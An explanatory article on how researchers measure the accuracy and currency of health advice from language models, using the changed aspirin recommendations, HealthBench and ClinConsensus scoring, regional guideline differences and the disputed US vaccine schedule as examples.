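# Measuring factual accuracy and outdated content in health advice from language models

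## What does it mean for health advice from a language model to be accurate?

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They get their medical knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text, and some can also search the web before answering. People ask them about symptoms, medicines and test results, and researchers grade the answers against current medical evidence. Researchers usually call what they measure accuracy, but the word covers several properties, and an answer can have one of them and lack another.

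*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots this way find the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the information is accurate, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know and would have trouble spotting a wrong answer.

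### A question about aspirin

Suppose a healthy 67-year-old asks a chatbot whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. Doctors call this primary prevention because the person has never had a heart attack or stroke and shows no signs of heart disease. Aspirin can prevent heart attacks by making blood platelets less able to form a clot. It can also cause bleeding, because it suppresses substances that protect the stomach lining. Whether the person should take it depends on which effect is larger for them.

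In the United States, the best-known answers come from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that judges whether preventive care does more good than harm in people without symptoms and gives each recommendation a letter grade. It has issued recommendations on aspirin twice in the past decade, and its advice for a 67-year-old changed between them.

USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (April 2016) made starting aspirin an individual decision (grade C) for people aged 60 to 69 with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. A healthy person can easily reach that level, because age weighs heavily in the standard risk calculator. The panel thought aspirin more likely to help people who had no raised risk of bleeding, could expect to live at least ten more years and would take it daily for that long.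 It suggested 81 mg a day as a practical dose. The recommendation was based partly on cancer prevention, because the panel at the time considered the evidence adequate that years of aspirin use make colorectal cancer less common.

On April 26, 2022, the USPSTF replaced its earlier advice on aspirin. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) recommends against starting low-dose aspirin for primary prevention at 60 or older (grade D). For people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more, whether to start is now an individual decision.

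The benefits and harms behind the change are closely balanced. Across 11 trials with 134,470 participants, low-dose aspirin cut the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. Across 10 trials with 119,130 participants, it raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%. It had no statistically significant effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease or from all causes. These relative effects seem to be much the same at every age, but older people already bleed more often, so a 58% increase in the odds adds more bleeds at 67 than at 50.

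The cancer benefit had also weakened. In the Women's Health Study, the only trial that tracked cancer cases beyond ten years, participants on aspirin had less colorectal cancer at 17.5 years of follow-up, but the effect did not persist in the years up to 26. The panel now calls the evidence on cancer inadequate. It also commissioned a simulation of people starting aspirin in their sixties. The effect on years of life weighted by health ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive, depending on heart risk, while the effect on unweighted years of life was generally negative.

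For people who already take aspirin, USPSTF treats whether to continue as a separate question from whether to start, with a different balance of benefit and harm. It suggests that stopping at around 75 may be reasonable. A good reply to the 67-year-old has to distinguish between starting aspirin and stopping it.

The 2022 recommendation still appears to be the panel's position in December 2026. In November 2026 the panel held its first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists topics from the agenda, and aspirin is not among them. In June 2026 the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2026) announced a scientific statement on aspirin-type drugs, including their use for primary prevention, and its advice on aspirin is less strict than the panel's. According to the key points reproduced by Guideline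 Central (2026), a site that collects medical recommendations, low-dose aspirin "might be considered" for people aged 40 to 70 with higher cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding, and doctors should avoid routine use in people over 70.

American health bodies disagree about whether a 67-year-old at high risk of heart disease should start taking aspirin. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 statement advises against starting, while another body says aspirin might be appropriate, with reservations. Anyone grading an answer therefore has to choose which recommendation to grade it against.

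Now suppose the chatbot replies as follows.

> Whether to take aspirin at 67 is a decision to make with your doctor. If your risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years is 10% or higher, and you have no particular risk of bleeding, a daily low-dose aspirin (81 mg) may be worth starting, especially if you are willing to take it for ten years or more. Aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack, and long-term use also reduces the risk of colorectal cancer.

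This is a fair statement of the 2016 advice. It is hedged and courteous, it refers the person to a doctor, and most readers would find nothing wrong with it. A model could easily produce it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers without looking anything up relies on fixed training data, which may contain standards that newer ones have replaced. The 2016 recommendation stood for six years, long enough for many web pages to repeat it.

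### Five properties of an answer

Is the sample reply accurate? That depends on which property the grader has in mind.

An answer is factually correct if each statement in it is true. "Aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack" is true and supported by the trials. The sentence about colorectal cancer is false, or at best claims more than the evidence now supports. An answer can be factually correct and still be poor. For example, a reply containing only the sentence about heart attacks would be correct but would leave out the risk of bleeding.

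A reply's completeness is how much it includes of what a good answer should contain. The sample reply is incomplete because it mentions bleeding only as a condition the person might already have. It leaves out that aspirin itself causes bleeding, which is the main reason for the current advice. A reply could cover dose, benefits, bleeding and when to see a doctor, and still be incorrect because it puts the age limit at 70 instead of 60.

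Advice is current if it matches the recommendation in force on the day the person asks. It is outdated if it matches an earlier recommendation that a medical body has since changed or withdrawn. The sample reply was current on April 25, 2022 and outdated a day later. Unlike invented advice, outdated advice once had the support of a real and respectable document, which makes it hard to catch by checking facts one at a time. For example, most of the trial findings on aspirin and the heart are consistent with both the 2016 and the 2022 recommendations. The panel mainly changed its judgment of the balance between benefits and harms at a given age.

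Reversals this clear are fairly rare. Of the 19 existing recommendations that the Task Force revisited in 2022, only the one on aspirin underwent a major revision, according to the medical news site MDedge. A random sample of health questions would therefore include few that could reveal outdated advice, so researchers who want to measure how current a model's advice is have to search specifically for superseded guidance.

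An answer is unsafe if the person could come to harm by following it, whether or not what it says is true. "Don't start, because aspirin does nothing to prevent heart attacks" gives the 67-year-old safe and current advice for a false reason. Telling a 55-year-old at high heart risk that aspirin is an individual decision is correct and current, but it is dangerous if that person takes a blood thinner and the reply never mentions blood thinners.

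The last property, grounding, applies to answers that cite sources and means that the cited source supports the statement attached to it. If the sample reply ended with a link to the Task Force's 2016 statement, it would be well grounded but still outdated. Models also give correct but poorly grounded advice, such as when they link to a page on a different subject. Readers will probably take a citation from an official body as a sign that the advice is current, but grounding alone doesn't show that.

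The properties overlap. The sample reply is less safe because it is outdated, and more misleading because it is incomplete. But two studies could both report their results as accuracy and still reach different verdicts on this reply. Most of it will pass if a study counts only false statements, but the whole reply will fail if the study compares its recommendation with the 2022 statement.

### Why exam scores no longer separate strong models

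For some years the standard test of a model's medical knowledge was a multiple-choice exam, usually with questions in the style of medical licensing tests, such as those in the widely used MedQA collection. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that the best models have since approached or exceeded 90% on such exams. Scores this high make it hard to tell the best models apart. On a 1,000-question exam, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way from sampling alone, so a model that scores 93% may be no better.

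Harder questions would restore some of the spread between models' scores, but the format would still reduce clinical reasoning to a choice among listed options. An exam version of the aspirin question would state the person's age, heart risk and bleeding history, then offer four or five courses of action. A model that picked "do not start aspirin" would get full marks. The score would not measure whether the same model, writing freely, would have warned about bleeding or asked about a past stomach ulcer that the person never mentioned. Much of the difficulty of giving advice is in deciding which facts matter, and the exam writer has already done this and put those facts in the question.

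Answer keys also go out of date. An exam written in 2018 would have the 2016 recommendation as its correct answer, so a model with outdated knowledge would score higher on that question than one that had learned the 2022 change. Unless someone revises the key, a high score on an old exam partly reflects agreement with outdated medical advice.

A low score on a multiple-choice exam is still informative, because a model that cannot pick the right treatment from a short list is unlikely to propose it unprompted.

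### The vocabulary of grading

To measure the other properties, researchers have models write full answers and then have someone read them. This calls for a few terms.

A grader is the person (often a physician) or language model that judges an answer. The grader uses a rubric, a written set of criteria or levels for scoring. A criterion is a single item of the rubric, such as "warns that aspirin increases the risk of serious bleeding", which the grader marks met or not met. The sample reply does not meet this criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses more than 60,000 such judgments by physicians for HealthBench, a large test of health conversations.

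The rubric is based on a reference standard, the source that counts as correct for grading. This may be the consensus of a panel of physicians. Often it is a clinical guideline, a dated set of recommendations that a medical society or health authority writes after systematically collecting the evidence and grading its strength. The Task Force's two aspirin statements are guidelines, and the date of each matters as much as its text. A guideline describes good care for a typical patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues observe that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from one, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences, so advice that differs from the guideline is not always wrong.

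Graders distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is recommending something harmful or wrong, and an error of omission is leaving out something the person needed to be told or offered. The sample reply contains both, because it presents aspirin as worth starting at 67 and never mentions that aspirin causes bleeding. Omissions are harder to notice because the grader has to know beforehand what the reply should have included, which a good rubric specifies.

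Contraindicated advice is advice to do something that the person should not do, given their condition, age or other medicines. It is a particularly serious error of commission. A clear example is telling someone with a history of stomach ulcers to start daily aspirin. USPSTF reported in 2016 that such a history makes serious bleeding two to three times as likely among aspirin users. The sample reply is harder to classify. The 2022 statement advises against starting aspirin at the recipient's age, which suggests that the advice is contraindicated. But the reply only says that aspirin may be worth starting, makes an exception for people at risk of bleeding, and leaves the decision to a doctor. Unless the rubric specifies how to classify such a reply, one careful grader might record a dangerous recommendation and another a moderate error.

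## What is an answer checked against?

Whether the aspirin reply is judged correct depends on the reference standard, and most researchers use physicians' opinions or guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 789 published evaluations of language models that dealt at least nominally with treatment. Of these, 89% used a guideline or human opinion as the standard. Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable tests that checked treatment advice against real patients' outcomes.

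### Physicians, alone and in panels

The simplest standard is one physician's judgment. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, relies heavily on it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and each rubric applies to one conversation. A physician can write criteria for almost any question, including those that no guideline addresses, and can also judge whether an answer was clear or kind.

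The weakness of checking answers against a physician's opinion is that nothing outside that opinion shows when the physician has made a mistake. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japanese physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to their own country. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control were defects in the original rubrics, unrelated to Japan or to translation. One criterion deducted eight points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should contain. Another rubric awarded seven points for stopping a medicine and also deducted ten for stopping it, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them.

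A panel of physicians should catch slips like these. HealthBench has a subset with 34 criteria that several physicians validated, on matters such as when to send someone to emergency care. But physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate. The clinicians disagreed on 1,258 of them, about a quarter, and there was no third vote or outside source to resolve these disagreements.

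Adjudication can break ties between raters. For the Japanese test, two physicians judged each answer independently, and a group centred on physician co-authors then settled their disagreements. This produces one label per item but takes a lot of physician time. The time allotted was an hour per case, just to adapt existing rubrics.

Writing criteria from scratch takes more people. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 141 physicians build 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that passed an initial screening. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians scored the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. The low score suggests that a panel asked for criteria will list nearly everything worth saying, which is much more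 than a competent doctor would say. It doesn't mean that two thirds of the care would have been wrong, because most of the physicians in the pool were residents, doctors write briefly, and the screening had removed cases that were easy for models.

### Reviews, guidelines and maintained references

A systematic review starts from a fixed question. Reviewers search for every relevant study, exclude some by rules they set in advance, and often pool the results. A review can settle whether a treatment has an effect and roughly how large the effect is, but not what a person should do. The pooled aspirin trials show fewer heart attacks and more bleeding, and someone still has to decide how many bleeds are acceptable for each heart attack avoided. Reviews are also limited to questions that somebody has studied, and they mostly report averages.

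Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty (high, moderate, low or very low) is how confident the panel is that the true effect is close to the estimate. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating for flaws such as inconsistent results or too few participants. Recommendations are either strong or weak, though some panels write "conditional" for weak. A strong recommendation means the panel expects nearly all well-informed people in that situation to want the treatment, while a weak one means it expects many to want it and a substantial number not to. Excellent evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation if it shows that benefits and harms are nearly equal. The Task Force's letter grades combine certainty with the size of the net benefit.

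Weak recommendations are hard to mark right or wrong. For example, the Task Force leaves aspirin as an individual decision for a 55-year-old with a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke. A reply can suggest starting aspirin or not starting it without contradicting the guideline, so a criterion that reads "recommends aspirin" would penalize a legitimate choice. A grader can instead check whether the reply presents aspirin as a choice and gives the facts that should decide it, above all the risk of bleeding. A reply that says "You should definitely take aspirin" overstates the strength of the recommendation, even if taking it would be right for this person.

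Clinical guidelines are plentiful. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents from the past ten years. A grader checking an answer to one patient's question still has to find the recommendation that applies, and may find two that conflict.

A grader can avoid that search by using a maintained reference. The editors of BMJ Best Practice condense guidelines and newer evidence into one article per condition and keep revising it. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, generated 4,561 patient scenarios from 436 of these articles. The articles give the grader broad coverage and a single answer to each question, but that answer is one publisher's and may differ from a specialty society's. Where evidence is scarce, the articles rely on expert opinion, so they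 still have some of the problems of physician judgment. The publisher's licence also prevents Google from releasing the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check the criteria.

### Should rubrics rest on guidelines?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks turning regional biases and individual physicians' quirks into a standard. The harm would be worst in low- and middle-income countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria can clash with local guidelines. Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training, and a model trained this way would learn the quirks.

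Their remedy is to link each criterion to a version-controlled guideline, stored with its edition so that anyone can see which text the criterion came from. Scores would give more weight to better evidence, as rated by GRADE, and an exception rule would let context override the guideline. For example, the criterion "advises against starting aspirin at 60 or older" would carry the label "Task Force, April 2022, grade D". If the Task Force replaced that statement, the test's maintainers could find every criterion that depended on it.

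The evidence about the effect of individual physicians' quirks is mixed. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explains only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, so consistently harsh or lenient graders have little effect. But they studied physicians applying criteria, and the contradictory points that the Japanese team found came from physicians writing criteria. A bias that most of the physicians share also would not show up as a difference between them.

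Opinion and guidelines may also be closer than the objection assumes. Kaul and Khurshid analysed HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test of conversations that medical professionals started. About 86% of the physicians' criteria about clinical facts or decisions had a direct basis in a passage from a guideline or similar document. In large studies they cite, actual care matches guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from ignorance or outdated training, but some may come from good judgment. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians given an abstract grading task defer to documents and leave out their own experience.

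Kaul and Khurshid consider this a loss, and their main example comes from a published case report about an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who often missed her medicines. The swelling was a side effect of one heart drug, diltiazem, and the diuretic she took for it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the diuretic and simplified the rest of her treatment, which worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, produced a plan it called "guideline-directed", which raised the dose of the diuretic and added two more types of drug. A rubric taken straight from a heart failure guideline could well score that plan higher than the physician's. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

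Official drug labels have a similar limit because they cover only approved uses, while in some fields 30% to 80% of prescribing is for other uses. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real patient whose pancreatitis resolved on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. With the label as its source of truth, Google's Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they attached the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty".

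One proposal is to test models on the results of randomised trials and, where there are none, on patient records. This would catch errors that physicians and guidelines share. But it works poorly for many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether a symptom can wait until Monday, because no trial has addressed them.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to what Mutisya and colleagues proposed. It links every criterion that states a medical claim to a supporting passage in a specific version of a source. A software agent flagged criteria with too little evidence, or with evidence that did not apply to the patient, and physicians reviewed each flag. Physicians also wrote the 6,411 criteria and set their weights. When other physicians graded one model's answers, they agreed least about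 whether the answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Linking criteria to sources lets outsiders audit a rubric, but someone still has to judge whether a recommendation fits the patient.

The results also show that a test of guideline knowledge alone would reveal little. Ten models each answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, but the best of them earned 45% of the available points when given a real laboratory report and no stated problem. The formats differ too much to attribute the whole drop to difficulty.

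Guideline-linked criteria are best justified when a strong recommendation exists and clearly covers the person asking. In other cases, a rubric needs to allow answers that depart from the guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues allow some departures by giving their top grade to any clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug of the same class.

### The correct answer depends on place

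BMJ Best Practice has a US edition and an International edition, which draws on British, European and other guidelines as well as American ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues had a model compare the two editions of 82 articles and extract real clinical differences, such as a different diagnostic threshold or first-choice drug. They turned these into 731 patient scenarios, each with a US and an International set of criteria. Seven Gemini models then answered both versions of each scenario, with the region stated in the prompt.

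Without search or supplied documents, the models' guideline adherence was 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions than on the International ones. Web search raised International scores by 4.2 points and lowered US scores by 0.4, probably because the models had already learned American practice well. Supplying the matching edition raised International adherence by 18.9 points to 77.0% and US adherence to 82.4%, which narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. Supplying the wrong region's edition pushed scores on both versions well below their levels without search or documents, so a search tool that finds a reputable foreign guideline can make an answer worse.

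Some errors would be hard for a patient to notice. On International cases, models sometimes mentioned the NHS or told people to call 999, the British emergency number, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers built these scenarios around disagreements between editions, so the 11.1-point gap is not a good estimate for everyday questions. They also had not checked their automated grader against physicians' judgments on this set. Both editions mainly reflect rich countries, so the results provide little evidence about the places that most concern Mutisya and colleagues.

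The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench shows that the criteria for a good answer depend partly on the country. A language model translated the conversations and drafted changes using Japanese sources. Five specialists then accepted, rewrote or deleted each item, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The changes covered emergency numbers, crisis helplines, drugs, insurance and guidelines. For example, Japanese blood-pressure categories replaced American ones, and advice to consult an insurer's list of approved providers became advice about screening through a municipality, employer or health insurer. About a third of the final 1,022 criteria contain changes specific to Japan.

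Swapping names was not always enough. In one case about a cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have made the rubric penalise a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients, so the criterion's logic had to change too. Specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, which suggests that a model can do most of the routine substitution. The physicians changed points and decided which criteria to split or delete, partly because the model was instructed not to make such changes.

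Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the adapted rubrics and with a plain translation. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, scored 0.51 out of 1 under the translated rubric, partly because that rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. The same answer scored 0.84 under the adapted rubric. Of the 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling for help, while 48 met the adapted one.

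Across all the conversations that had stayed the same, 17.7% of verdicts flipped on criteria whose text had changed. Regrading alone flipped 7.3% of verdicts on unchanged criteria. Yet the average score rose by only 0.027, and the models kept nearly the same ranking. A translated test may be good enough for choosing between models, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to give someone in Japan.

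### When official bodies disagree

Specifying the country does not always settle which answer is correct. For years, a grader marking advice on childhood vaccines in the United States could use the federal schedule. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* describes how that schedule was set before 2025. A committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, reviewed the evidence with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and doctors' organisations took part.

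Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then remade the committee. In September 2025, the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to TIME's *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025). In January 2026, the CDC changed the childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's, according to Techdirt, a news site sharply critical of the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, arguing that the government had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported in March that they had won a temporary order against the changes. The government appealed. President Trump also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump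 Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, which *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) presented to parents in August. The lawsuit concerns procedure, so a grader could not use even a final ruling to decide which schedule is better medicine.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which vaccines a baby needs. To test the answer, researchers could name the health body they grade against in the question, for example by adding "according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' August 2026 schedule". This makes the answer easy to mark, but the test then measures recall of a named document, and few parents ask that way. Researchers could instead name the body only in the rubric, which keeps the question natural. They are then choosing one body's advice over another's, and should say so when they publish the score.

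Accepting more than one answer works when the dispute is mild. On aspirin for a 67-year-old, the Task Force and the American College of Cardiology consider much the same trials and both urge caution, so a grader could reasonably pass a reply that follows either. For vaccines, the same approach would give full marks to a reply that followed whichever schedule the model had learned, even one that a court had halted.

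The remaining option is to grade how the answer reports the dispute. Criteria could require it to state that the federal and paediatric schedules have diverged, attribute each recommendation to the right body, and give dates. This probably fits the vaccine question best, but an answer could meet these criteria by listing positions without helping the parent decide what to do, so the rubric should also require a usable next step. The rubric may also need to treat insurance coverage and medical advice as separate questions. Federal recommendations have traditionally influenced whether insurance pays for a vaccine, so an answer about coverage might have to follow the federal schedule even where the medical advice follows the paediatricians.

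## How does a rubric turn an answer into a score?

After choosing a reference standard, researchers need a way to score answers against it. Some use a single overall scale, where the grader reads the whole answer and picks a level, say from 1 for very poor to 7 for excellent. Others write a list of criteria for each question and add up the points for the ones an answer meets.

An overall scale takes little preparation and lets the grader weigh everything at once. A grader who knows the 2022 aspirin recommendation can give the sample reply a 2 because its main advice is wrong, even if the rest is polite. But the score doesn't record that reason, and another grader might give the same reply a 4 for sending the person to a doctor. A list of criteria takes much longer to prepare because someone has to write a new list for every question, but it shows where an answer gained and lost points, and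 each criterion is narrow enough for a language model to judge.

### HealthBench, step by step

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, is the best-known test that uses lists of criteria. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were generated automatically and others came from people trying to make models fail. The conversations cover several languages, and the users include patients and health professionals.

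Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. An automated grader then marks that reply. OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 model as the grader, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The grader receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns a verdict of met or not met, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version in the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. It judges each criterion in a separate call.

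Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to things a good reply contains, and negative points to things it should avoid. The documentation illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. Four criteria are worth 22 points together: explaining why people need insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6) and telling her to consult her doctor about doses (4). Inventing clinical information costs 8 points, and an overly technical explanation costs 2. The score of one reply is:

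> score = total points of all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

A reply that does all four good things and neither of the bad things scores 22/22, or 1. If it also invented a clinical fact, it would score 14/22, or about 0.64.

Because the denominator contains only positive points, a reply that loses more points than it earns scores below zero. HealthBench keeps these negative scores when it averages over conversations and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative average becomes 0. This probably happened to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored exactly 0.0 on the hardest conversations in a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5. A clipped zero could come from a model whose replies were useless or harmful.

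HealthBench also sorts its criteria into five "axes":

| Axis | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness, such as asking for missing information | 16% |
| Communication quality | 8% |
| Following instructions | 4% |

Two thirds of HealthBench's criteria concern something other than medical correctness, so a model can raise its score by giving more complete answers while making as many false statements as before. Researchers can apply the formula to the accuracy criteria alone, and Inspect Evals has an option for this. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals (482 conversations) and global health (1,097), but none is about superseded guidance. The closest is responding under uncertainty (1,071), which includes evolving medical knowledge along with ambiguous symptoms.

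Two subsets of HealthBench have their own scores. HealthBench Consensus includes 3,671 conversations and uses only the 34 criteria that several physicians validated, which makes its grading less noisy. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that are difficult for models. OpenAI's o3, one of the top models when the test came out, scored 32% on it.

Averages also hide how much a model varies from one attempt to the next. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench, where a model answers the same conversation repeatedly and only its poorest reply counts, is a third lower than average performance. A patient usually gets one reply and can't tell whether it is one of the poor ones.

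HealthBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same grader. Inspect Evals measured o3 at 0.51 on 250 conversations using GPT-4o mini, a cheaper grader than the one in OpenAI's paper, which reported 0.60. Sampling error is too small to explain that gap.

### Scoring the aspirin reply

The table below shows an invented rubric, in HealthBench's style, for the healthy 67-year-old who asks whether to start daily aspirin, and how three possible replies would score on it.

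| Criterion | Points | Thorough but outdated | Thorough, and says to start | Correct, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against starting at this age | +8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says not to stop existing aspirin without advice | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks about heart disease | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the person to start | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
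| **Total out of 20** | | **12** | **4** | **8** |

The sample reply that followed the 2016 advice meets none of the positive criteria, so it scores 0. A strict grader might read "may be worth starting" as telling the person to start, which would make the score −8/20, or −0.4.

Suppose a more thorough answer gives the same outdated advice, that starting daily aspirin is an individual decision, but adds a paragraph about bleeding, a warning about stopping and a question about heart disease. It earns 12 of 20 points, or 0.6, despite failing the one criterion that addresses the person's question. If it goes further and tells the person to start, it still earns 4 points. The reply "At 67, don't start daily aspirin if you have never had a heart attack or stroke" is correct and current but scores only 0.4.

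This happens because good points offset bad ones in a sum. Raising the weight of the main recommendation has a limited effect. At HealthBench's maximum of 10 points, the thorough but outdated reply would still earn 12 of 22 points, or 0.55. Penalties also have less effect in rubrics with more positive points. An 8-point penalty lowers the score by 0.4 when 20 positive points are available, but by only 0.13 when 60 are.

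Adding up points makes sense when each item has some value of its own, as in a leaflet about living with diabetes. It works poorly when a question has one decisive answer. For such questions, the rubric's writers could set a score of zero, or a low maximum score, for any reply that gets the main recommendation wrong. They could also publish both the total score and the share of replies that got the main recommendation right, or grade the severity of possible harm separately.

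### A minimum before any credit

ClinConsensus, the Chinese test with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, uses a different calculation. Zheng and colleagues chose 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. All criteria count equally, and there are no penalties. Zheng and colleagues objected to using the share of criteria met, the simplest score, because it rewards replies that are correct only in scattered parts. Such a reply could meet several minor criteria while leaving out a key safety check or the follow-up.

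Their alternative gives no credit until a reply meets at least 10 criteria, and a growing amount after that:

> credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the reply meets fewer than 10

A reply that meets 9 of the 30 criteria (30%) gets no credit. Meeting 15 gives a credit of 0.29, meeting 20 gives 0.52, and only a reply that meets all 30 gets full credit. The published score is the average credit over all replies, multiplied by 100.

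The threshold of 10 comes from the physicians whose answers met 34% of the criteria, an average of 10.19 per case, which Zheng and colleagues rounded down. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would get no credit. Zheng and colleagues warn against using 10 as a universal safety threshold.

Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average. With the threshold, their scores ranged from 17.8 to 32.9. Each model lost between 19 and 22 points, so the threshold changed the comparison between them relatively little.

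It also doesn't solve the aspirin problem, since it depends on how many criteria a reply meets, not which ones. An outdated reply that met 20 of 30 criteria would still get a credit of 0.52. Some of those 20 could be general, since only about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case and many of the others concern matters such as clear communication. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

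### Why long answers score well

Each extra sentence in a reply is another chance to meet a criterion. If the rubric has few penalties, a model can score well by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

Rubric scoring became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, after Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that OpenAI's o1-preview had surpassed physicians on most tests of clinical reasoning. The most quoted result came from cases about managing patients, on which the model scored 89% and physicians 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to the journal republished on Substack, allenlimd argued that the rubric had largely measured how many items an answer listed.

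One question asked which tests were needed to investigate a patient's unexplained weight loss. The rubric offered 19 points across 22 items and had no penalty for wrong or unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned 1 point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. A model that listed everything could therefore get close to 19, far more than a physician who ordered only the three or four tests most likely to find the cause. A real patient would have had to undergo all the tests the model listed.

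Overall scales can have the same problem. In another part of the study, graders rated test plans from 0 to 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four specialists. Graders gave the plan a 1, for "helpful". A grader can penalize excess on an overall scale only if its levels include excess as a fault. Similarly, graders gave full credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of unlimited length. On 101 cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66% of the time and in its top ten 81% of the time.

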